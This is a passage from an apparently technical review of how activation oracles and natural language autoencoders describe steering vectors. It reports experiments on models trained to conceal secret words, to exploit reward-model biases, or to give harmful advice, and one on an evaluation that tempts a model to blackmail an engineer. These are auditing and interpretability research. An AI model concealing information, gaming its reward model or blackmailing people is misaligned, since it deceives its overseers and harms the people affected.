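These results go from words to a vector, while description goes from a vector to words. An experimenter could run a description of a steering vector through the reconstructor and check whether the rebuilt vector has the same effect as the original. If it did not, the cause would be unclear, just as the researchers could not tell whether the reconstructor, the layer or the choice of a single token was responsible when the edit failed on the couplet.

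### Oracles that learn to overlook a concept

When an oracle misses a concept in an altered model, training it on that model's activations can make it worse at detecting the concept, as Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book"), trained an oracle on each copy's activations, and asked the oracles to name the secret word. The table gives the results for copies trained only on Taboo conversations, in a version of the game where the model gives helpful hints.

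| Model whose activations the oracle was trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The damage was specific to the word. When the researchers trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the moon oracle did the reverse.

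The secret word was evidently still represented in the oracle's activations, but the oracle had learned not to output it. Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a property in an activation, on the oracle's late layers. The probes identified the secret word far more often than chance. This is not conclusive, because the probes may partly have recognised which fine-tuned model the activations came from rather than the word itself. But when the researchers removed the fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 of the oracle, the secret word became more probable in its answers.

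Bersia and Gaintseva did not identify the computation responsible. One plausible reason is that all the oracles learned from the same general questions. Every training activation would contain a trace of "leaf" that never helped with an answer, so the oracle would learn to ignore it. If so, training a reader on activations from a steered model could fail in the same way, because the steering vector is also in every example. The experiment used one model and five common nouns. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret.

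### Descriptions that do not come from the activation

A reader can also produce a good answer just by recovering the text that the target model was processing and answering from that, or by using its own general knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested for both in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using two older methods. One is Patchscopes, which puts an activation into a copy of the model with no extra training and lets the copy continue a prompt. The other is a reader trained on question-and-answer data about system prompts. Oracles were later trained partly on the same data.

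The first test used questions about facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. On Llama 3.1 8B, the trained reader averaged 64 percent and Patchscopes 38 percent. The same model, given the text and the question but no activations, also averaged 64 percent. A high score on such questions therefore does not show that a reader has learned anything from the activations beyond what was in the text.

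To separate the reader's knowledge from the target's, Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as a home country and a favourite food, and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies. At first the names fitted the attributes, so a reader could guess a person's country from the name. The trained reader got 72 percent of the countries right. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its score dropped to 3 percent. With invented names and invented attributes, both methods scored zero on everything, although the target model had learned the facts.

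They then reversed the setup, giving the invented facts to the reader but not to the target. A faithful reader should have scored zero, because the target's activations did not contain those facts. The trained reader scored between 12 and 45 percent, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some answers must have been correct by chance, but the higher scores suggest that the reader was using the facts it had been given.

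Newer readers do better on some of these points. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles, which had more varied training, can recover biographical facts that a model learned through fine-tuning. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B either a document or NLA texts about the document's activations, then asked about the writer's age or native language, or when the document was written. For almost all of the 32 phrasings, the model was more accurate with the NLA texts. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, could often infer the answers from the document, so the information was there, but Qwen3-8B could not report it from the document alone.

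In steering experiments, the errors a reader can make depend on whether it receives the steering vector v alone or h', the activation after steering. With v alone, there is no prompt to recover, so the reader cannot succeed by repeating it, although it can still fill in details from its own knowledge. With h', much of its answer may describe the prompt, and it may omit the vector entirely.

NLA texts also contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on a passage about Korean historical records, and it named a specific Joseon dynasty source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. A single steering vector has no neighbouring tokens, so checking for recurrence works only if the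 experimenter reads the activations of steered text.

### How training changes the text

The wording of an NLA's text depends partly on its warm start. Researchers retrained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with the released code and added a sentence about the destruction of Carthage to every warm-start summary. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 iterations, but false content was much harder to remove. An NLA that started from deliberately false summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one that started from honest summaries, yet a judge rated only 0.7 percent of the first NLA's claims as true. The honest version scored 7.6 percent, down from 21 percent before reinforcement learning. Both NLAs used a small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, so these rates probably understate what larger NLAs achieve.

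Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by having another model reward true statements during training. With the reward applied throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For an announcement of a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, their ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the truth reward called it an academic event involving Korean language or culture, which was correct but much less informative. Applying the reward only for the last 50 iterations avoided most of the vagueness and made the descriptions more accurate, but made the NLA somewhat less likely to mention a steering vector's concept.

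More training does not always help either. All the evaluations improved over the first 100 iterations. After that, the NLA got worse at mentioning the method behind a mathematical answer and at identifying the period of a book, even though its reconstructions kept getting better. It continued to improve at naming Taboo words and steering concepts for most of the training. A reader that does well on one kind of content can therefore do poorly on another, and its FVE gives little indication of which kinds it handles well.

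### Adding and subtracting activations

Researchers build many steering vectors by subtracting one average activation from another, but an NLA's training contains only single activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the readers could cope with such arithmetic. They used the released NLAs for four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and a standard set of word analogies, of which the best-known example is that king minus man plus woman gives queen. For each analogy they recorded the activations for three words and gave the reader

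h(king) + h(woman) − h(man)

At the best position, the token of the word itself, the expected fourth word appeared in 80 to 87 percent of the texts, depending on the model. The subtracted word almost never appeared. The added word in the place of "king" appeared in 27 to 34 percent of the texts, and the added word in the place of "woman" appeared in 45 to 78 percent.

The reader might have reached "queen" by association, so the researchers looked at the analogies in which the activation for the third word alone never led it to mention the answer. In these cases, the combined vector still produced the answer in 77 to 82 percent of the texts. Among texts that mentioned neither added word, the share was 91 to 95 percent. The result depended heavily on position, and no model's reader mentioned any of the words at the token that names the speaker's role.

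Rearranging the sum shows how close this is to steering:

h(woman) + [h(king) − h(man)]

The part in brackets is a steering vector built from one pair of words, and the whole expression is the activation for "woman" steered with it at strength 1. The readers were describing a steered activation, and mostly doing it well. But "queen" describes the outcome of steering. A description of the vector itself would be something like "makes the person royal", which an experimenter would have to infer from several outcomes.

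The sum differs from a steering vector in another way. If every activation consists of a shared part m and a word-specific part c, then adding two activations and subtracting one leaves one copy of m, so the result still resembles an ordinary activation. In h(king) − h(man), m cancels, leaving only the difference between the word-specific parts. Blasi Núñez and colleagues think that pure differences are probably unlike anything the NLA was trained on, so the figure of 80 to 87 percent may not apply when a reader is given a steering vector alone.

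#### Concealed words

Next, they tested the NLA on activation differences alone. For each of the four models, they took 20 copies fine-tuned to play Taboo, ran each copy and the original on the same neutral prompts, and subtracted the original's activations from the copy's. The prompts never mentioned the secret word. They had the NLA write four texts for each difference and counted a success if any contained the word.

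The NLA recovered the word for most of the fine-tuned copies but, unexpectedly, did best on tokens before the user's message, such as those of the system prompt and the formatting around it. These tokens are the same whatever the user asks, so each copy gives only one difference vector per position, and the NLA names the word either nearly every time or almost never. Within the user's message, success rates were more even and mostly below 30 percent. If the NLA missed a word at one of the early positions, it usually found it at another, so an experimenter who took the difference at only one token could easily have missed the word.

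The reader also output "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for copies that were hiding other words. A reader that outputs "book" for a vector built from books may therefore not be responding to the vector's content, so its descriptions of unrelated vectors are needed for comparison.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained two of the NLAs further on activation differences and analogies, with a bonus for texts that contained the right word. They used six secret words for training and seven others for the final test. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of texts that named the copy's own secret word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent, while mentions of other copies' words mostly stayed below 2 percent. For Gemma-3-12B, it rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent, and the training did not help it name the words it had almost never named before. As the Qwen reader got better at naming the words, it mentioned hints,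 secrets and other signs of concealment less often.

#### Misaligned fine-tunes

A trait or a habit is harder to read than a single noun. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used three copies of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. A language model acting as an auditor tried to work out what the fine-tuning had done from the output of one method, and received a grade from 1 to 5. Karvonen and colleagues say a 2 on this rubric means the auditor identified the subject area.

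| Fine-tuned on | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Questions to both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

In the last column, the auditor could ask the original and fine-tuned models up to five questions but saw no activations. Both readers beat this baseline on average. The Activation Difference Lens did best, but it is not a trained reader. It applies Patchscopes and the logit lens to the difference vector, and also shows the auditor what the model writes when steered with that vector. Part of its advantage may come from showing the vector's effect on behaviour, which neither reader does.

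The NLA scored low partly because of how its texts presented information. They usually opened with a label for the genre and format, a pattern it learned in training, and mentioned the subject only in passing. One began "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". Because the labels recurred in nearly every text and the subject did not, the auditor took the labels to be the main finding. Some of the texts contained the right information, but the final description left it out.

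### Readers tested on steered activations

Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on steering vectors more directly. They built vectors for 58 concepts, each from 64 pairs of passages, and added them to Qwen3-8B at layer 12 while it read ordinary web documents. They left out a 59th concept, xylophones, because its vector did not make the model talk about xylophones. After the steered model had computed its later layers, the NLA described the activations, and another model judged whether the description was noticeably about the concept.

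They give the scores only in charts. Their standard NLA, trained on layer 24, mentioned the concept more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18 than when it read layer 24. An NLA that received the activations of 28 layers at once was more sensitive to the steering, which they note is not surprising because its input includes the layer where they added the vector. So if the standard NLA misses a concept at layer 24, it may still find that concept in an earlier layer of the same steered model.

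Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known biases in the model that scored its answers. NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on a layer near the middle often mentioned these biases as a known phenomenon. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

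Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also steered Opus 4.6 with a vector for the belief that someone is testing it. They built the vector from two matched prompts, only one of which said so, and added it at every layer at a strength of 0.1 in either direction. They then ran the NLA on 50 random tokens of each response. On all six evaluations, steering towards the belief raised the number of responses with at least one NLA text that mentioned testing, and steering away from it lowered that number. This held even for evaluations where the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

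That result is encouraging, but the grader was looking for one topic that the researchers had chosen in advance. Noticing an expected concept somewhere in 50 texts is easier than working out what an unlabelled vector does. The NLA also missed the topic in an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA's texts for tokens right next to that statement did not mention this suspicion.

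In both experiments, the NLA described activations that included the prompt, the steering vector and the effects of later layers. Neither experiment gave it v alone or used its text to instruct an unsteered model. They therefore provide evidence about whether a reader detects a known concept, but not about the harder question of whether its description could replace the vector.

### When the reader does not name the concept

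Activation readers nearly always produce text. An NLA writes a fluent paragraph or two whether or not it can identify the vector, and an oracle usually answers the question. In practice, "silence" means text that contains no useful information about the vector. An experimenter can recognise it only by knowing what the text should have said or by comparing it with texts about other vectors.

Bazzani and Mossing give three reasons why information might be missing from an NLA's text: it may not be in the activation, the training may not reward mentioning it, or the NLA may not yet have learned to report it. All three can apply to a steering vector. The first may apply to the backdoor vector that Wang and colleagues trained, which seemed to work by directing the model to information in the prompt. A reader given only the vector could not supply that information, however well trained.

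The formula from the previous section, 1 / (1 − p), roughly estimates how strongly a missing description suggests that none exists. Before the extra training, the Qwen reader in Blasi Núñez and colleagues' experiment named the secret word in 9.2 percent of its texts. For a similar vector, one text without a recognisable concept would multiply the odds that no description exists by about 1.1. After the extra training, the factor would be about 1.6. Several texts about the same vector add less evidence than independent attempts would, because at some positions a reader finds a word nearly always or hardly ever.

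The factor is much larger for readers that rarely fail. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracle for the original model named 94 percent of the secret words, which gives a factor of about 17. The NLAs' success with analogies would give a factor of 5 to 8. But the oracle was tested on models hiding one of five common nouns, and the NLAs on sums that still contain an ordinary activation, so these factors may not apply to a vector for a style or a habit.

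## Activations outside the normal range at high steering strength

A model that is good at describing steering vectors can still fail on one with a plain meaning if the experimenter adds it too strongly. Suppose a vector for weddings makes a model mention them occasionally at strength 2, and the experimenter raises the strength to 20 to make every reply about weddings. This may work, but the model may also repeat "wedding" until the reply ends, even when asked whether it notices anything unusual. The vector's direction is the same at both strengths, but at 20 the later layers receive activations unlike any they processed in training, and their output becomes crude or meaningless.

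Even a weak steering vector almost always produces an activation that no prompt reproduces exactly, so this explanation depends on how unusual the activation is and whether the later layers can still process it properly.

Activations outside the normal range can cause two separate failures. The steered model can break down, which damages both its behaviour and its self-report. Or an activation reader can receive an input unlike those in its training, which damages only the description. A reader may therefore fail to describe a vector that steers well, or correctly describe one that makes the steered model produce gibberish.

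### What a larger strength does to an activation

Let ρ be the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation:

ρ = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

If v is perpendicular to h, the steered activation h' = h + αv is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs h and αv, so ρ alone determines its length and direction relative to h. The table gives both, with direction measured by cosine similarity.

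| ρ | Similarity of h' to h | Similarity of h' to v | Length of h' relative to h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 5.10 |

Steering at ρ = 0.25 barely changes the activation's direction, but at ρ = 5 the activation points almost exactly along v at every token, whatever the prompt says. The activation still contains information about the prompt, but most transformers rescale activations before each computation, so that information makes up only a small part of the next layer's input.

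Steering changes both the direction and the length of an activation, with different effects. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated these effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations. Classifiers given only the direction did almost as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only the length did little better than guessing, so these concepts, at least, are represented mainly in the direction.

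They then steered each activation to a chosen similarity γ with the steering vector and varied its length separately:

y = βr (γs + √(1 − γ²) u)

Here r is the original length of the activation, s is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and u is the unit vector along the part of the activation perpendicular to s. At β = 1 the activation keeps its original length. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the damage by perplexity on ordinary encyclopedia passages. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. The scores for the target behaviour stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all the β values they tried.

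Ordinary addition lengthens an activation as it turns it, as the table shows, and the extra length seems to help. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations equally far with and without the extra length, the longer versions did less damage at high γ. They suspect that a strong concept displaces other information if the activation has to keep its original length. They tested this at only one layer per model, three-quarters of the way through. Still, the result means that two interventions with the same effect on the target can differ considerably in how much they impair the model's ability to describe itself.

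### The usable range

Every vector needs some minimum strength to change behaviour, and above some higher strength the replies stop making sense. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, mapped the range between these two points with 1.4 million steered replies, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. Another model sorted the replies into those that lacked the concept, those that included it and answered the prompt coherently, and those that no longer addressed the prompt coherently. One reply in the last group, from a vector that adds emojis, was just a row of emojis.

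As strength rose, the first group shrank and the last one grew, so the share of successful replies rose and then fell. The strength at which it peaked and the width of the range around it differed greatly between concepts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took the replies from no visible effect to incoherence. The strength needed also depended on how the researchers had built the vector. On two of the models, vectors taken from a trained classifier needed about 20 times the strength of vectors made by subtracting averages.

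The vectors made by subtraction succeeded in only 9 to 12 percent of replies, across all the strengths tried, when the concept was a surface feature such as capital letters or emojis. They succeeded in 20 to 30 percent for broader concepts, such as a persona or the habit of asking a clarifying question. "Respond in uppercase" is very easy to describe, so a narrow usable range doesn't show whether the target can be put into words.

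The range of useful strengths can be very narrow in larger models too. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added vectors at the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B and tested the model on 313 harmful requests. At strength 1, all 313 replies passed a coherence test, but only one was also harmful in the intended way. Only 63 replies passed the coherence test at strength 3, and only 4 did at strength 5. A researcher who tested only strengths 1 and 5 would find almost no coherent misbehaviour, because the vectors rarely produced the intended harm at 1 and made nearly all replies incoherent at 5.

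*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting across five categories of behaviour. Steering also nearly halved scores for staying on topic. This complicates the plug-in test, because an unsteered model that follows a correct description will usually write coherent, on-topic text. If the judge's score rises with damage to the text as well as with the target behaviour, the description cannot close the whole gap. If the score measures only the target behaviour, the description may close the gap even though its replies look nothing like the steered ones.

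### How naming changes with strength

In the concept-injection experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the model's success at naming the injected concept also rises and then falls as steering strength increases. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at strengths 2 and 4, with similar results at both. At lower strengths, it usually denied noticing an injected concept. At higher strengths, the concept dominated the reply. With "vegetables" injected, the model answered "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and with "dust" injected it reported a faint speck of dust, as though it could see one. At even higher strengths, it often produced garbled text.

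However, a model that mentions a concept may not be able to name it when asked. In Lindsey's test with unrelated yes-or-no questions, the model mentioned the injected concept more often as the strength rose, and at sufficiently high strengths it answered neither yes nor no. An outside model that compares such replies might still identify "vegetables" at strengths where the steered model can no longer give a sensible answer about itself.

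*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested Gemma-3-27B at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and found that the model most often both detected and named the concept at strength 4. With the direction that drives refusals removed, the model became incoherent at higher strengths, so the paper tested that version at strength 2. A change that makes a model more likely to report a concept can therefore also lower the strength at which it becomes incoherent.

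Lederman and Mahowald show how coherence limits these experiments. They used strengths of 3.5 to 6 for Qwen3-235B. Llama 3.1 405B rarely reported an injection at strengths of 3 to 6, and at 11 its replies were almost all incoherent, which left a range of 7 to 10. Coherence also depended on the injection layer, falling sharply around layers 65 to 75 in Qwen and 50 to 60 in Llama.

Lederman and Mahowald calculated detection and naming rates only from replies that were coherent or that denied having any thoughts. Excluding garbled replies is reasonable in a study of introspection, because they aren't evidence either way, but it can make a strong vector look easier to describe than it is. Qwen named the injected concept most often at layer 70, in 13.9 percent of the replies that counted, and that layer is within the range where its coherence dipped. They accepted settings where as few as 5 percent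 of replies were coherent. If a model named the concept in 14 percent of its coherent replies, and only a quarter of its replies were coherent, it would name the concept in 3.5 percent of all trials. The concepts that leave a reply coherent at high strength may also be the ones with the weakest effect.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that stronger injections are easier to detect. But to name the concept, the later layers must turn the activation into the right word and fit it into a sensible answer, and strong steering interferes with this. Somewhat above the best strength, we would therefore expect a model to say "Yes, something is wrong" and then guess the concept badly, although a model that never had access to the concept could give the same reply.

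Pearson-Vogel and colleagues switched the vector off before asking the question. This avoids part of the problem, because the vector no longer interferes while the model writes its answer. But a vector that was too strong can still spoil the answer, which depends on what the model stored while the vector was active.

### Measuring distance from normal activations

"Outside the normal range" needs a number, or it can excuse any failure. There are several ways to get one, and each misses something.

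| Measure | Calculation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relative length | ρ = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖ | Whether activations ordinarily vary in the direction of v |
| Covariance-weighted distance | √((h' − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h' − μ)) | Damage that builds up in later layers |
| Activation shift | 2(1 − cos(h', h)) / σ² | Changes in length |
| Perplexity ratio | Perplexity on ordinary text with steering, divided by perplexity without it | Fluent replies that ignore the question |
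| Judged coherence | Ratings of the replies by a person or another model | Disruption that does not show in the text |

In the second row, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the model's activations on ordinary text. Suppose activations typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by half a unit in another. A shift of 5 units is then half a standard deviation in the first direction and ten in the second, though ρ is the same for both. The part of the distance in this row that comes from steering, α√(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v), is the signal-to-noise ratio that Fonseca Rivera and Africa used to predict detection. Calculating it requires a reliable estimate of Σ, and therefore a large sample of activations, because they have thousands of dimensions.

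Blasi Núñez and colleagues introduced activation shift to measure how far fine-tuning moves a model's activations, but it also works for steering. They rescale all activations to the same length and divide the squared distance between the old and new ones by σ², the typical spread of activations across neutral prompts. A value of 1 means the change is about as large as this spread. Because of the rescaling, σ² cannot exceed 1, so if v is perpendicular to h, steering at ρ = 2 gives a value above 1.1 in any model. At ρ = 0.25, the value could be from 0.06 upwards, depending on σ².

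Fluency measures are more direct, but they can be misleading. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B towards and away from persona traits and compared the judged coherence of its replies with perplexity and with standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following. Coherence fell earlier and more steeply when the vector amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. Perplexity did not fully reflect this difference, and the instruction-following test did not detect the early stages of the breakdown. So a low perplexity ratio does not by itself show that a steered model is coherent enough to describe itself.

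Reply length can also distort a comparison. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared only the first 50 tokens of each reply because the unsteered model wrote several hundred tokens and the steered model wrote far fewer. Under fixed-strength steering, cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) rose as the strength increased, consistent with the loss of coherence that a judge reported.

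#### Predicting a breakdown from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues tested whether such measures predict the outcome before the model has finished its reply. They let the steered model write a few tokens, then ran the unsteered model on the same text, so any difference between the two sets of activations came from steering. They trained a classifier on these differences to predict whether a reply would lack the concept, succeed or break down.

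With difference-of-means vectors, the classifier's macro-F1 (1 is perfect) was about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones. It caught 87 to 93 percent of the breakdowns, which were the easiest outcome to recognise, but often mistook successes for replies that lacked the concept. The first two tokens carried more than three-quarters of the weight in its predictions, so signs of a breakdown usually appear almost at once.

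The classifier relied mostly on how closely the steered activation, and the change in it, pointed along v, and less on how far the activation had moved. These quantities are related, and a classifier can use one in place of another, so the result does not show that distance is harmless. It does suggest that experimenters should not set the same distance limit for every vector. Fan and colleagues first tried the strengths that the classifier favoured, and reached about 98 percent of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11 percent as many tokens. An experimenter can therefore find a usable strength with little compute before asking anyone to describe the vector, provided they can already judge whether it has worked.

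### What an activation reader loses by rescaling

Activation readers have a different problem with strength, because rescaling removes the vector's length. For a natural language autoencoder, the rescaling is

N(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of entries in h. If the experimenter gives it a steering vector alone, multiplied by a positive strength α, then α cancels:

N(αv) = √d · αv / (α‖v‖) = N(v)

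The descriptions at strength 2 and strength 20 therefore differ only because the reader samples its words at random. Blasi Núñez and colleagues show that the reward for reconstructing an activation z as ẑ is −2(1 − cos(z, ẑ)), which depends only on direction. Training would therefore not reward the autoencoder for mentioning length even if it could.

For the wedding vector, the reader would presumably write "weddings" at both strengths, which matches the steered model's behaviour at strength 2. At strength 20, the steered model repeats one word, which an unsteered model told to write about weddings will not do. The description would therefore do badly in a plug-in test at strength 20, even though it is right about the vector.

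Rescaling also hides how short a vector was. If two average activations are nearly the same, the difference between them is short and may be mostly noise. Rescaling brings it up to full length, and the model will probably describe it as fluently as any other vector. An experimenter should therefore measure ‖v‖ and check that the vector changes behaviour at all before trusting a description of it.

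Giving the reader the steered activation h' instead of v restores some of the lost information. The direction of h' depends on steering strength, as the table of ρ shows, so the reader's description should shift from the prompt towards the vector as the strength rises. But the length of h' is still lost. At ρ = 5, an activation five times its ordinary length reaches the reader at the ordinary length, so the reader's input doesn't show how extreme an activation the later layers of the steered model received.

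The reader's injection strength is separate from the steering strength. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which trains models to describe SAE directions, matches lengths as activation oracles do, with an adjustable multiplier. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) found that a larger multiplier helped slightly in general and raised the score on hallucinations from 79 to 85 percent. Its runs on Qwen3-8B did significantly worse when they replaced the token's embedding outright, as natural language autoencoders do, although this was not a formal comparison. A poor description may therefore come from a badly chosen injection setting in the reader, which changing the steering strength would not fix.

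A steering vector made by subtraction can be unfamiliar to the reader even at a fixed length, because it lacks the part that ordinary activations share. One check is to have the autoencoder rebuild the vector from its own description and compare the quality with that for ordinary activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this for the activations of fine-tuned models, and quality dropped noticeably only for the largest of their four original models. A poor reconstruction of a steering vector would suggest that the vector is unfamiliar, but it could also mean that the reader never learned to put that kind of content into words.

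### Fluent replies and the test at lower strength

Many vectors change behaviour without damaging the text, which is a serious objection to blaming failed descriptions on high steering strength. Every success in Fan and colleagues' data was a coherent reply that contained the concept. The vectors that Wang and colleagues trained for risky choices left the model able to answer questions about its own attitude to risk. If the describer fails even at a strength where the vector works and replies are fluent, abnormal activations do not explain much by themselves.

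To support this explanation, an experimenter has to show that the describer can name the vector at a lower strength. The experimenter steers at a series of strengths and records how strongly the target appears, how coherent the replies are, and whether the describer names the vector at each one. If the describer fails at strength 8 but succeeds at strength 4, and the behaviour is still present at 4, then strength was the problem. The experimenter should then run the plug-in test against the behaviour at strength 4, since the description comes from that strength. If the behaviour persists in fluent text as the strength is lowered and the describer never names it, excessive strength is not the cause.

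Self-report can also fail because the steering strength is too low. A vector may be strong enough to change a reply but too weak for the model to detect, in which case a missing description at strength 1 is no more informative than one at strength 8. Injecting vectors for known words at the same settings would show whether the model can name any vector under those conditions.

The hardest case is when lowering the steering strength lets the model name the vector's concept but also removes the behaviour. The describer may output "weddings" at strength 2, where the replies are ordinary, and nothing useful at strength 8, where the behaviour appears. The low-strength description is true of the vector's direction but doesn't explain the behaviour. The disruption itself may cause the behaviour, in which case any vector that pushes the activations equally far from normal would cause something similar.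 An accurate description would then describe the breakdown, such as "repeats short phrases and ignores the question", and would have little to do with the vector's concept.

Alternatively, the direction may have a specific effect that begins only at high strength. Changing the strength cannot separate these two explanations, because the behaviour and the abnormal activations appear together at every setting. It also cannot show that the target is impossible to describe, since only the disrupted model has failed to describe it. It is better to test a description from an outside model that compares the replies, because that description does not depend on the disrupted model's ability to report on itself.

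## Vectors that produce several effects at once

A steering vector can change several things at once, so no single phrase describes it even when it works at a strength that leaves replies fluent. Vectors made by subtracting the average activations of one set of texts from those of another are especially likely to do this, because they also include unintended differences between the two sets.

### An example with three parts

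Suppose a researcher subtracts activations on everyday questions from activations on medical ones, and the result is

v = a + b + c

where a makes the model talk about medicine, b makes it refer to research studies, and c makes its replies longer. A judge rates from 0 to 10 how closely a reply resembles the steered replies. In this invented case, unsteered replies score 1 and steered replies score 9.

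| Description given to the unsteered model | Score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0% |
| Talks about medicine | 5 | 50% |
| Talks about medicine and refers to research studies | 7.5 | 81% |
| Talks about medicine, refers to research studies and writes long replies | 9 | 100% |

The description "talks about medicine" is true and covers the largest effect, but it closes only half of the gap. If the judge had rated only medical content, it would have closed nearly all of the gap, and the test would have missed the other two effects. A plug-in test can reveal a mixture only if its score covers all the effects.

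An activation reader may also miss the smaller parts. Suppose a, b and c are perpendicular, with lengths 3, 2 and 1. Then v has length √(9 + 4 + 1) ≈ 3.74, and its cosine similarity is 0.80 to a, 0.53 to b and 0.27 to c. A reader trained mostly to name one concept at a time would probably output "medicine". An outside model that compares replies might detect a difference in the replies' length first, because a short component can have an obvious effect.

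The example assumes that the effects add up. The parts of the vector do add in the activations, but the later layers are not linear, so one part can strengthen or cancel the effect of another.

### Accidents in the data

Some parts of a vector come from accidents in the data. Suppose a share p₊ of the texts with the behaviour and a share p₋ of the texts without it are about some topic, and that the topic adds a vector t to the activation. Subtracting the averages gives

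v = a + (p₊ − p₋) t

If 60 percent of the texts with the behaviour mention cooking and 20 percent of the others do, v unintentionally contains 0.4t, where t is the vector for cooking.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that such side effects matter. They built vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets on two chat models, using the activations at the answer. The options were labelled A and B, and in some datasets they were "Yes" and "No". The researchers randomised which option showed the behaviour so that the vector would not simply favour a letter or a word. They then added each vector at seven strengths and measured how quickly the score of the answer showing the behaviour rose, relative to the other answer, as the strength increased.

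The vectors still worked better when the matching answer had a particular label. A vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) worked better when that answer was B, and a vector for self-awareness worked better when it was A. Vectors also tended to work better when the matching answer was "Yes". These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. The bias may come from how the later layers respond to the vector. A component of v that favours B would also produce such a bias, but balanced data should have removed most of that component.

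In other cases the accidental part makes up most of the vector. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct pairs of statements and asked whether the first implied or contradicted the second. The model correctly answered that "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice". But it never answered "contradiction", even when the second statement was that Alice is married to herself. They built a vector from the difference between activations on questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. When they added this vector only to questions about the rules the model got wrong, the model answered all of them correctly.

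They then added the same vector to questions the model already answered well. Its accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 percent, largely because it now answered "contradiction" to these too. In the data, success on a contradiction nearly always coincided with the answer "contradiction", so the vector had mostly captured a preference for that label. It is therefore more accurate to describe the vector as "answers 'contradiction'" than as "detects contradictions", which is what its builders wanted. The effect is easy to describe, but a researcher who looked only at the questions the vector was built to fix would probably describe it incorrectly.

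#### Planting a topic in the data

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately skewed the topics in a dataset to measure how much an accidental feature of the data can affect a steering vector. They took ten concepts from AxBench, sorted the instructions in the data into five topic groups, and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90 percent of its examples from a single group. For each concept, they subtracted the average over all the classes of text from the concept's average.

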